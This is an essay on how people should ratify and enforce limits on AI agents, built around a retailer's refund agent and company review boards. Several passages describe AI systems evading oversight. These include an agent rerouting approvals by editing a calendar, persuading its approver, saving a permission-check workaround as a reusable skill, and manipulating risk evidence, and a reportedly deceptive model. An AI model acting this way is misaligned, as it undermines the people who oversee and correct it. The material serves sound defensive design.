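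It is safer to give the agent no live channel to the approver. The agent can submit one short written case, a colleague can check each claim against the records, and the approver can decide from the checked version. A short case reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater even when its arguments were no longer than a human's. The retailer can test the arrangement by having the agent argue for a change known to be bad and seeing whether the approver approves it.

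### Sub-agents and successors

All five routes stay open if the agent can have another program do what it may not do itself. For permissions, Zhang and Zhang require that a sub-agent receive no more authority than its parent has and no more than its subtask needs. They also forbid combining two separate permissions to justify one action. The same reasoning applies to information and persuasion. If the refund agent may not write the head of payments' report, its sub-agents may not write it either. A sub-agent also cannot serve as an independent reviewer of a proposal, because the refund agent wrote its instructions. Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents can have hidden prompts and separate memories and credentials, so a tester who tries only the main agent's credentials may miss a way in.

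Successors are harder to deal with. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds a workaround for a permission check and saves it as a reusable skill. Later workflows use the skill, and a model trained on those workflows may learn the workaround. Deleting the skill does not remove the workaround from the model. They also cite research in which one model passed a trait to another through generated data that did not visibly express it, so reading the training data may not reveal the problem.

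Zhang and Zhang leave open how to withdraw permissions across generations and when a descendant counts as a new agent. Until there are good answers, it seems prudent to treat every new version as a new agent and repeat the checks before it inherits the previous version's permissions.

### Who may change the approval mechanism

In Zhang and Zhang's scheme, a person who authorizes an agent sets a fixed ceiling on what it may ever do. Below the ceiling, the authority in force can shrink freely and can grow if the agent meets conditions that the person set in advance. The retailer might set the ceiling at refunds of 200 euros, start the agent at 50 and let it work its way up. No record of good behaviour, however long, would take it to 201. The rule is

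P = P_proposed ∩ B

where B is the set of effects under the ceiling, P_proposed is the authority that someone proposes to activate, and P, the authority in force, contains only what the two have in common.

The proof that the agent stays under the ceiling is a chain of three inclusions:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P ⊆ B

An action's effects must stay within what the monitor checked, what it checked must stay within the authority in force, and that authority must stay within the ceiling. These limits hold only if every action with protected effects passes through the monitor and the agent cannot alter the monitor.

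Changes to the approval mechanism need a higher authority than changes to the task. If a retailer mistakenly raises its refund agent's working limit from 50 to 100 euros, the ceiling still caps each refund at 200. If someone weakens the gate or the approval policy, that ceiling no longer limits refunds, even if it is still in the file. Zhang and Zhang therefore require such changes to go through a path outside the agent's authority, and want the system to refuse actions if the enforcement changes in any other way. They present a formal model and have not measured how often real agents outgrow their permissions.

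Under the model, if an agent can produce all the evidence for its own promotion, for example by passing tests that it runs itself, the retailer should assume for security purposes that the agent already has all the autonomy the ceiling allows. To stop an attacker from getting the agent past its 50-euro limit, the retailer must make promotion depend on at least one condition that the agent cannot fulfil alone, such as a manager's countersignature.

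Gong and colleagues propose a similar rule for self-improving systems. A weakened procedure for admitting skills can affect many later updates, whereas one unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it. They want approval of changes to evaluators and update procedures to stay with an authority that the proposed change cannot modify or replace. A proposal to require one signature instead of two therefore needs two signatures. A proposal to replace the head of payments as approver should go to someone above her, such as the finance director, not to her replacement.

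### A checklist for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer has made the arrangements below for changes to the 200-euro limit.

| Question | The retailer's arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent, or any tool it can call, write to the rules or the approval record? | Both are on a server where a tester tried every credential and could only read | Pass |
| Can the agent affect who approves, or what happens if nobody answers? | Proposals go to the head of payments or, when she is unavailable, to the deputy named in the department's calendar, which the agent can edit | Fail |
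| Does the approver see records that the agent neither selected nor wrote? | She works from a report that the finance team draws from the payment system | Pass |
| Can the agent affect what the approver gains from a yes? | Her pay does not depend on the speed or number of refunds | Pass |
| Can the agent argue with the approver? | It may submit one page, and a colleague checks the claims first | Pass |
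| Do the same limits bind sub-agents and new versions? | Sub-agents get a subset of the agent's permissions, and each new version repeats these checks | Pass |
| Who can change any of these arrangements? | Only the finance director, from an account that the agent's tools cannot reach | Pass |

The agent has access to the calendar because it books calls between customers and staff. But if it fills the week of the head of payments with calls, the calendar shows her as unavailable, and a proposal to raise the limit to 500 euros goes to the deputy. The agent could also replace the deputy's name with that of a temporary worker who approves everything. The record would then show a real approval from a member of staff, and a tester who looked only for forged approvals would find none.

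The retailer can fix this by moving the deputy's name to a file that only the finance director can edit, and by leaving the 200-euro limit in force until the head of payments or that deputy decides. It should also look for the same fault in the way single refunds reach staff, because the limit assumes that the people who approve large refunds judge the claims for themselves.

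## Named human experts as approvers

The approver should be a person, such as the head of payments, because automatic checks apply a limit but don't set it. Someone has to decide on the retailer's behalf how much fraud, delay and customer annoyance to accept. This is the specification authority that Ghanem reserves for people. The owner of a requirement is entitled to decide what the system ought to do, even though they may judge it badly.

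A named person can also be held to account. Ghanem notes that under current rules, responsibility for an AI system's risks falls on a person or an organisation, never on the system. People tend to take more care over decisions they expect to have to justify.

Neither argument requires an expert to approve every refund. Ghanem separates the accountable owner, who decides the rules, from the operators who approve single actions and the supervisors who watch the system and can halt it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that approving single actions is not enough. A company's agents produce more requests than people can properly review, and an agent can reach the approval step through a series of actions that each look harmless. One well-judged rule covers thousands of refunds, so an expert's time is better spent on the rules.

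### The appointment

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) takes two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. The field must be regular enough to learn, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback. The head of payments meets both conditions for refunds, because false claims show up in her losses. A security manager asked to approve the rule "the agent never copies itself to another server" may never have seen an agent do this, so seniority is little evidence of how well that manager will judge the rule.

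Goldfarb and colleagues work at Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations from expert judgement and so benefits when that judgement is valued. Their way of choosing experts is still worth copying. The company gives candidates cases it has already scored, along with some ambiguous ones, and assesses how carefully they reason. A retailer could test candidates in the same way, using several old refund rules whose results it knows.

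The letter of appointment should cover at least six things:

| Term | What the retailer provides | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | An approver who has handled refunds and fraud for years | She cannot decide sample claims without the agent's analysis |
| Knowledge of the system | A briefing on the agent's tools, the records it can write to and every change since the last version | She first hears of a new tool after an incident |
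| Time | Half a day for each draft, taken out of her other duties | She approves drafts faster than anyone could read them |
| Access to evidence | Her own login to the payment records, and the right to question the testers | She sees only summaries |
| Power to refuse | A rule that her refusal stands, whatever the launch date | Managers ask her to "approve for now" |
| Protection from dismissal | Removal only by the board, with written reasons | The director of the launch writes her appraisal |

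An expert who refuses a draft has to state what the refusal rules out. In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described refusing several permission requests and then seeing the agent carry on by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. If the head of payments rejects a draft that would let the agent refund 500 euros without review, the next draft could let it issue the same amount in vouchers, so she should write that no customer may receive 500 euros in any form without review.

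### Who signs what

The head of payments is responsible for the requirement, so she may approve the 200-euro limit, the retailer's acceptance of the fraud that will get through below it, and the decision on whether vouchers count. She has no way of knowing whether the formula means the same as the sentence stating the requirement, or whether any of the agent's tools can write to the approval record, so she may not sign off on either.

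A technical specialist, such as a security engineer who did not help build the agent, should sign those statements. The specialist can also confirm that the tests rejected the broken gates and that, as far as they know, the list of what the tests leave out is complete. But the specialist may not approve 200 euros as low enough, however strong their views on fraud. An assumption such as "one claim leads to one refund order" needs both signatures because it depends on both the payment software and how staff handle claims.

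An invariant should take effect only when the owner and the engineer have each signed a separate statement. If both sign the same page, each may assume that the other checked the limit.

The rule about customers' data is a harder case because it protects people who did not choose the head of payments and cannot remove her. Her signature shows what the retailer wants, but not what its customers would accept.

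### Experts and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms classified correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced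 ones. Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures don't predict error rates in a hospital.

Knowing about AI is not enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Doctors who could consult sound AI advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose advice had deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

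One remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and swapped the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar one with fewer. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click to ask for the suggestion. Taken together, these three designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an approver's complaints are a poor reason to drop such a procedure.

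Before opening the AI's draft, the head of payments reads the written policy and a sample of past claims, then writes down the limit she would choose and the cases it must block. If she changes her mind after reading the draft, she records why.

Experts who record a judgement before seeing an AI's advice can still be misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, they abandoned a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

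Apparent evidence can be particularly misleading. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when the AI was wrong and a doctor had been right, the doctor dropped the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the AI, compared with 2 of 25 where none seemed to. So if a draft cites clause 4 of the refund policy, the head of payments should have a colleague read clause 4 and say what it requires before seeing how the draft interprets it.

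Targeted warnings may help as well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors used AI advice that was wrong in half the cases. Those who also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models, scored 7.6 points higher. Dratsch suggested in an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. That is a reason to put the approver's name on the decision, though doing so can't replace the other precautions.

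### Approval fatigue

People who must approve many requests soon stop reading them. The best figures come from coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that users approve without reading. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

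Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most such requests with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, compared with 43 percent among those who did not. The survey relied on volunteers' self-reports, but it does not support the idea that conscientious people who know the risks will read every request.

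Ratification may be different, since an approver sees a few rules instead of hundreds of commands. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. That suggests people look harder at larger, rarer decisions, although plans may also be wrong more often, or less to a user's taste.

The retailer should keep ratification rare. It could start with at most four drafts in a sitting and lower that number if the head of payments misses more faults in the later ones. No good evidence supports an exact number, because a command takes seconds to read and a draft invariant may take hours. Refusing should take no more work than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

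The content of an approval request matters as much as how often the approver sees one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A draft invariant should come with a few examples of refunds it would block and a few it would allow.

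Approval fatigue also affects what an expert should ratify. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. One group could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant then asked to do something outside its task, they agreed 67 percent of the time. A group that had to decide on every action individually agreed 40 percent of the time. The two rates are only loosely comparable because the rule-setters saw only requests they had chosen to see.

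The refund limit is also an "ask" rule, because it allows a refund of any size if a clerk approves it. Before the head of payments ratifies it, she should find out how many refunds each clerk approves and rejects in a day. If the clerks approve nearly everything, she may want to add a "never" rule, such as a ban on refunds above 2,000 euros.

### When experts disagree

Goldfarb and colleagues had experts apply the same written standards to AI answers about the news. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two experts reached 0.83 and 0.69 on measures of source quality, and agreement on neutrality was 0.72. These scores are respectable, but the experts had detailed standards that others had refined for consistency. Two people asked to choose a refund limit from scratch may well agree less.

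When approvers disagree, the response should depend on what they disagree about. Forum AI treats repeated disagreement over a standard as a sign that its definition is ambiguous, and rewrites it. If the head of payments and the fraud manager interpret "one order" differently, the draft should go back to its author. If they disagree about how many claims a lower limit would delay, they can check by replaying last year's refunds.

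Some disagreements remain after both steps because the two people would accept different risks. Forum AI then asks a larger group, which decides by majority vote if it cannot agree. For a refund limit, it seems better to let the owner of the requirement decide, since that is the owner's role, and to keep the current rule until then. On a technical matter, such as whether the agent can forge an approval, the owner should not be able to overrule the specialist.

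The losing side should record its dissent in a form that someone can check later. "At 200 euros, I expect false claims below the limit to exceed 20,000 euros a month by June" is more useful than "I think 200 is too high" because it gives the retailer a date and a figure to check.

### Planting faulty drafts

The retailer can test how well its expert finds faults by using the method Ghanem recommends, which is to seed the work with known faults and measure how many the reviewer catches unaided. A reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing its work.

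Suppose the retailer is introducing agents in several departments, and over three months the head of payments receives 40 drafts. An internal auditor has planted 8 of them. In one, an approval for any order counts for every order. In another, the condition is reversed. The head of payments knows that the auditor plants faults, but not how many or where. The auditor keeps a sealed list of the planted drafts and withdraws them before any can take effect. A rejection counts as a catch only if she names the fault, because otherwise she could get a perfect score by rejecting every draft.

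She catches 5, so her catch rate is 5/8 = 62.5 percent. With so few planted drafts, the uncertainty is large. An exact 95 percent confidence interval includes every true catch rate p that passes two tests: the chance of catching 5 or more out of 8 is at least 2.5 percent, and so is the chance of catching 5 or fewer. The chance of catching exactly k is

C(8, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k drafts out of 8. The interval runs from about 24 to 91 percent. She might miss three faults in four, or fewer than one in ten.

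The result is still a reason for the retailer not to assume that she finds nine faults in ten. If her true rate were that high, she would catch 5 or fewer only about 4 percent of the time.

It can also roughly estimate how many of the 32 real drafts she wrongly approved. Suppose she refused 5, all for faults that colleagues later confirmed. If she also catches 62.5 percent of real faults, about 5 ÷ 0.625 = 8 drafts were faulty, and about 3 of those are among the 27 she approved. Across the interval for her catch rate, she would have missed anywhere from none to about 15. The estimate assumes real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, and they may be harder.

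The retailer should therefore take these steps:

1. Hold the 27 approved drafts until a second qualified person has read them, starting with those that carry the greatest risk.
2. Go through the three missed faults with her. If all were inverted conditions, add a replay of past cases to every draft. If all came late in a sitting, reduce the load.
3. Check how many sound drafts she refused, since an approver can raise her catch rate by becoming suspicious of everything.
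4. Keep planting, with new kinds of fault each time.

If she kept catching the same share of planted drafts, 25 out of 40, the interval would narrow to about 46 to 77 percent. Narrowing it to 10 points either way would take roughly 90 drafts. Few approvers will see that many in a year, so a company with several approvers might pool their results to learn which faults its procedure tends to miss. It should not dismiss anyone over a single batch of eight drafts.

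### Will experts fall behind?

A sceptic could object that all this supports a reviewer whom AI will soon outperform, or already does, and there is evidence for that. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent, and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using it still did not clearly beat the AI alone. In Anthropic's experiment, testers mostly approved the dangerous commands, whereas the automatic check blocked 89 percent of them.

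The objection is therefore largely correct for questions with a known right answer. A retailer should use model checkers, tests and AI reviewers to find errors in formulas, rather than rely on its head of payments.

The choice of limit is different because only part of it is a question of fact. An AI may be better than the retailer at predicting that a limit of 150 euros would save 20,000 euros a year and make 900 more customers wait, but it is up to her to decide whether the saving is worth the wait. Even if an AI predicted her decision, she would still be entitled to make a different one.

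This defence works only if she understands what she is choosing between. If she can't tell what a rule would do, her signature adds accountability but no judgement. The retailer can have the drafter restate the rule as cases she can judge, or it can restrict the agent until a simpler rule is enough. She can understand a cap of 20,000 euros a month on all unreviewed payments, however clever the agent is, provided the gate counts every payment. The cap will sometimes delay valid refunds, which the retailer has to accept. If neither approach works, she should refuse to approve the rule.

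Planted faults can give some warning that the expert is no longer keeping up with the agent. If she catches fewer with each new version, despite having enough time and evidence, the retailer should stop relying on her for that kind of rule. But the test covers only faults that somebody thought to plant, and a more capable agent may find one that nobody at the retailer could have imagined. Ghanem accepts that the case for these human roles depends partly on the current state of machine reasoning and could change.

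## Review boards inside AI companies

A retailer's head of payments can judge the refund limit for an AI agent, but not whether one of the agent's tools can forge an approval. If she leaves, the retailer loses what she has learned. A standing board helps with both problems because its members have different expertise and it continues when one of them leaves. New members can read in its minutes why the limit is 200 euros and not 300.

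Review boards are slow. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company chose in October 2024 not to have its directors approve safety tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. Boards also spread responsibility among their members. And if the members owe their jobs to the chief executive, they may defer to management on the drafts that management most wants approved.

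### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI companies use boards for weightier rules than refund limits, but some of the rules have the same form. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches "High" capability, meaning that it could add to existing routes to severe harm, to have sufficient safeguards before release. For every model m:

released(m) ∧ high(m) ⇒ safeguarded(m)

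A payment gate can check whether a refund exceeds 200 euros, but a rule requiring sufficient safeguards can't be checked automatically. Someone has to decide whether each model's safeguards are sufficient, and whoever decides can loosen the rule by accepting weaker safeguards, even if its wording stays the same.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, makes recommendations, management decides, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set out this arrangement in April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

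Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives roles to the chief executive, the directors, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member who carries out the policy, and the Trust is a group of trustees that elects most of the directors. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them.

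| Decision | Who decides | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic changes its policy, including the thresholds | The directors, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The directors consult the Trust |
| Anthropic approves an ordinary Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | They inform the directors and the Trust afterwards |
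| Anthropic approves a Risk Report that leans on the risks other companies already create | The directors and the Trust, who must both agree | Staff experts draft the report |
| OpenAI accepts the safeguards for a model | Management | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the directors' committee oversees |

The Trust therefore has a say in the thresholds but a veto only in the third case, where Anthropic argues that its models add little to dangers that exist anyway, and only if that argument plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. The policy doesn't specify who judges this, but it leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so a member of staff may decide when the Trust has a veto. The policy handles redactions better, because any one of the officer, the chief executive, the directors or the Trust can declare a report "significantly redacted". If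 the report covers a sufficiently capable model, that declaration forces an outside review.

Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*, reported in 2024 that OpenAI's committee could also delay a launch over safety concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member at first but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The advisory group is less independent because its members work for the managers they advise.

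Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. The February 2025 version left approval of plans for dangerous models to internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council, and gave no outside body a veto.

Who appoints a board's members can matter as much as what the members may do. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explained in October that Anthropic's board then had seven seats, four for the Trust to fill and three for shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, held two of the shareholders' seats. One of the Trust's seats was vacant, so its directors had no majority, and if the two groups split three to three, the chief executive could break the tie.

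Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November. The structure proposed in its filing gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust still elects most directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from day-to-day pressure by management, but the company still has some power over them.

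### Two stops in the autumn of 2026

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI's framework leaves final decisions to management, so management presumably decided to drop the release.

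Anthropic paused at an earlier stage of a model's development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on 30 November a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the announcement. Amodei wrote "We recently decided" and named no officer, board or trust. He said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

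Neither stop needed a new rule. Anthropic's policy leaves the company free to pause whenever it sees fit, and a company can always decline to release a product. The head of payments could likewise switch off the refund agent on a Friday night because something looked wrong, without knowing the right limit. On Monday, someone would have to decide under what condition the agent may run again, and that decision is ratification. It is harder than stopping because the condition will bind every later case, including cases where the company badly wants a different answer.

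Amodei's announcement implies such a condition, since he wrote that the next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security". That wording doesn't specify who approves the standard or who decides in January whether Anthropic has met it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress, so the people who ordered the pause can also end it.

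One of Amodei's other measures looks more like an invariant. He wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Someone could check the condition "No use of a new frontier model for capabilities research in its first 14 days" against the company's logs. But the trial is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it whenever it wants.

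Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a company has really paused. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time on the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would blow the whistle on a sham pause. Nolan reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. That would be a lot of effort for a sham pause, but the evidence still comes from Anthropic itself.

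### Who writes a model's values

Companies also write documents that describe how a model should behave in general. Anthropic has Claude's constitution, which grew to 79 pages in January 2026. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which pairs principles with sample requests and acceptable and unacceptable answers. A few provisions are safety invariants, such as the rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. Most of the constitution is reasons and priorities, which no gate could enforce.

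*Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) found that company employees write most AI constitutions, with some outside consultation. It names Joe Carlsmith as a principal author of Claude's constitution. No independent body settles disagreements about what a provision means. Google has no stand-alone constitution, although a reader could piece together something similar from its other publications.

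Anthropic has a published procedure for changing the threshold at which it treats a model as dangerous, but Claude's constitution contains none for changing the model's values. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic expects the document to change in important ways but doesn't name anyone who must approve the changes. Mowshowitz thinks it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, since it is a second draft at best. That is a good argument against requiring a large majority, but a company can name an approver without making amendment hard.

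An approver should also ask which systems a document binds. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri notes that Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not some specialized ones, and that models for the US military need not be trained on it. In February 2026, when the Defense Department demanded use of Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. By Abiri's account, Anthropic relied on limits in its contract, and the constitution played no part in the refusal.

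### A voice for the model, but no vote

Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to promise to consult at least two parties about any change to the constitution: Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company who has led its work on Claude's character, and the latest version of Claude Opus. If Anthropic overrode either of them, it would have to say so publicly. Anthropic already promises in the constitution to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it.

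There are good reasons to consult the model, since it has to apply the text and can search for ambiguities faster than any committee. One reader noticed that the constitution used "person" in a sense that includes Claude, then told Claude never to deceive people into thinking they were talking with a person. A model that found ten mistakes like that would be worth consulting even if nobody trusted its values.

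Giving the evaluated system a vote would let it help approve its own rules. Its vote would also be hard to interpret. A model trained on the current constitution may defend a clause because the clause is wise or because training taught it to. A model with bad values might support any change that protected those values. The constitution acknowledges that people cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and abilities deserve that kind of trust.

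Claude may not always be limited to giving its opinion without a vote, since Anthropic aims to give it more autonomy as trust increases. Mowshowitz worries that AI systems unworthy of such freedom will be able to convince people that they are worthy. A proposal to give the model a vote should therefore go to an approver that the model has had no chance to persuade.

Publishing every override would give the model more influence than commenting alone, but less than a vote. The model couldn't block anything, but a company might drop a sensible restriction to avoid announcing that its model had objected. It would be better to publish the model's comments and the company's answers whether or not the company follows the advice. The retailer could do the same on a small scale by asking several fresh copies of the refund agent which cases a new wording leaves unclear. A colleague would check their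 written answers before the board saw them, and only people would count towards a majority.

A model can still refuse a task, but its refusal doesn't change the rules. Abiri describes a passage under which Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

### Setting up a board

Suppose the retailer now runs agents in several departments and wants a board of five to ratify their invariants.

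A company should choose the members of its review board for what they can judge. A retailer, for example, might pick the head of payments, a security engineer, a data protection lawyer, someone from customer service who hears the complaints, and an outsider it does not otherwise employ. The director in charge of launches can present a draft but shouldn't sit on the board. General experience of running companies is not enough. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety.

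A change that Anthropic made in July 2026 shows the kind of knowledge a board member may need. One of the company's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. Anthropic specified that a model does not cross this threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. It argues that in such a case the trend would probably continue instead of accelerating. A director who cannot follow this argument cannot tell whether the change clarified the threshold or loosened it.

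The board also needs a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part. The retailer could require four of the five members, including the one whose subject is at stake. If a seat is empty or the quorum isn't met, the old rule should stay in force. Anthropic's vacant seat shows why the chief executive, who will often be behind the proposal, shouldn't break ties.

The choice between a majority and a veto makes a large difference. Suppose each of the five catches a faulty draft 62.5 percent of the time, as the head of payments did with the planted drafts, and that they judge independently. If three votes are needed to reject a draft, the board rejects about 72 percent of the faulty ones. If any member can reject it, the figure is

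1 − 0.375⁵ ≈ 0.99

or 99 percent. But suppose each member also objects wrongly to one sound draft in ten. A majority would then reject fewer than 1 percent of the sound drafts, whereas a veto for everyone would reject 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent. A reasonable compromise is to let members veto only within their own subject, and to make them name the fault and say what would cure it.

These figures hold only if the members judge independently. If all five read the same summary and miss the same fault, their five approvals provide no more assurance than one. Each member therefore needs the same direct access to evidence that a single expert would need, and should write down a view before the discussion. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Report, so people outside management also know what it contains. The company also warns that advanced AI systems may come to do much of the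 research behind risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence. A board should therefore receive some of its evidence through a channel that the evaluated system can't affect.

A review board should record dissents and the reasons for them. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to publish their disagreements with a Risk Report, but its policy does not require directors or trustees to do the same. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the directors receive a quarterly account of those reports. The retailer could show dissents to everyone who works with the agents and publish those that concern customers' data, leaving out details that would help a thief.

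Finally, board members need the same protection from dismissal as a single expert. The retailer could appoint them for three years. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, but the trustees themselves vote on who serves next. This keeps management out of the decision, though it may also keep out people who disagree with the trustees.

### Signs of a board that approves everything

A board that has never refused a proposal is not necessarily lax, because drafters may repair weak proposals before submitting them. Changes to the drafts are better evidence. If no draft changed after the board's questions, or if the board's reasons repeat the proposal word for word, the board probably contributes nothing beyond its formal approval. Another bad sign is a launch date that management announced before the board met. Conditional approval is also a bad sign if nobody later checks whether the conditions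 were met.

A board should be especially careful when management asks it to relax a rule that the company has just broken or is about to break. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses under the first version of its policy, including a round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline. The next version allowed six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That is plausible, and a three-day delay hardly matters, but a board that hears such a request should ask whether it would have approved the change before the deadline passed.

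Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, suggest grading companies' policies from A to F on seven criteria. Two of the criteria bear directly on boards: whether the people who carry out a policy have the power to do so, and whether outsiders scrutinize it. Alaga et al. propose setting the grades through surveys, expert workshops or audits, but admit that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively. A company can get firmer evidence about its own board by planting faulty drafts and checking whether the board catches them, as it would to test a single expert.

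### The case for inside boards and the case against

The companies' first argument is speed. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company could lose its lead if an outside body took three months over every rule. Insiders also know the systems best, and Anthropic says no well-established organizations or procedures exist for the kind of outside review it wants. Confidentiality is another concern, because a full Risk Report may describe training methods or information that someone could exploit to cause harm.

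Confidentiality is the weakest of the three arguments for keeping outsiders off the board, because Anthropic plans to show outside reviewers almost everything and bind them not to disclose it. The arguments from speed and knowledge are stronger, but they are better reasons to include insiders than to exclude outsiders.

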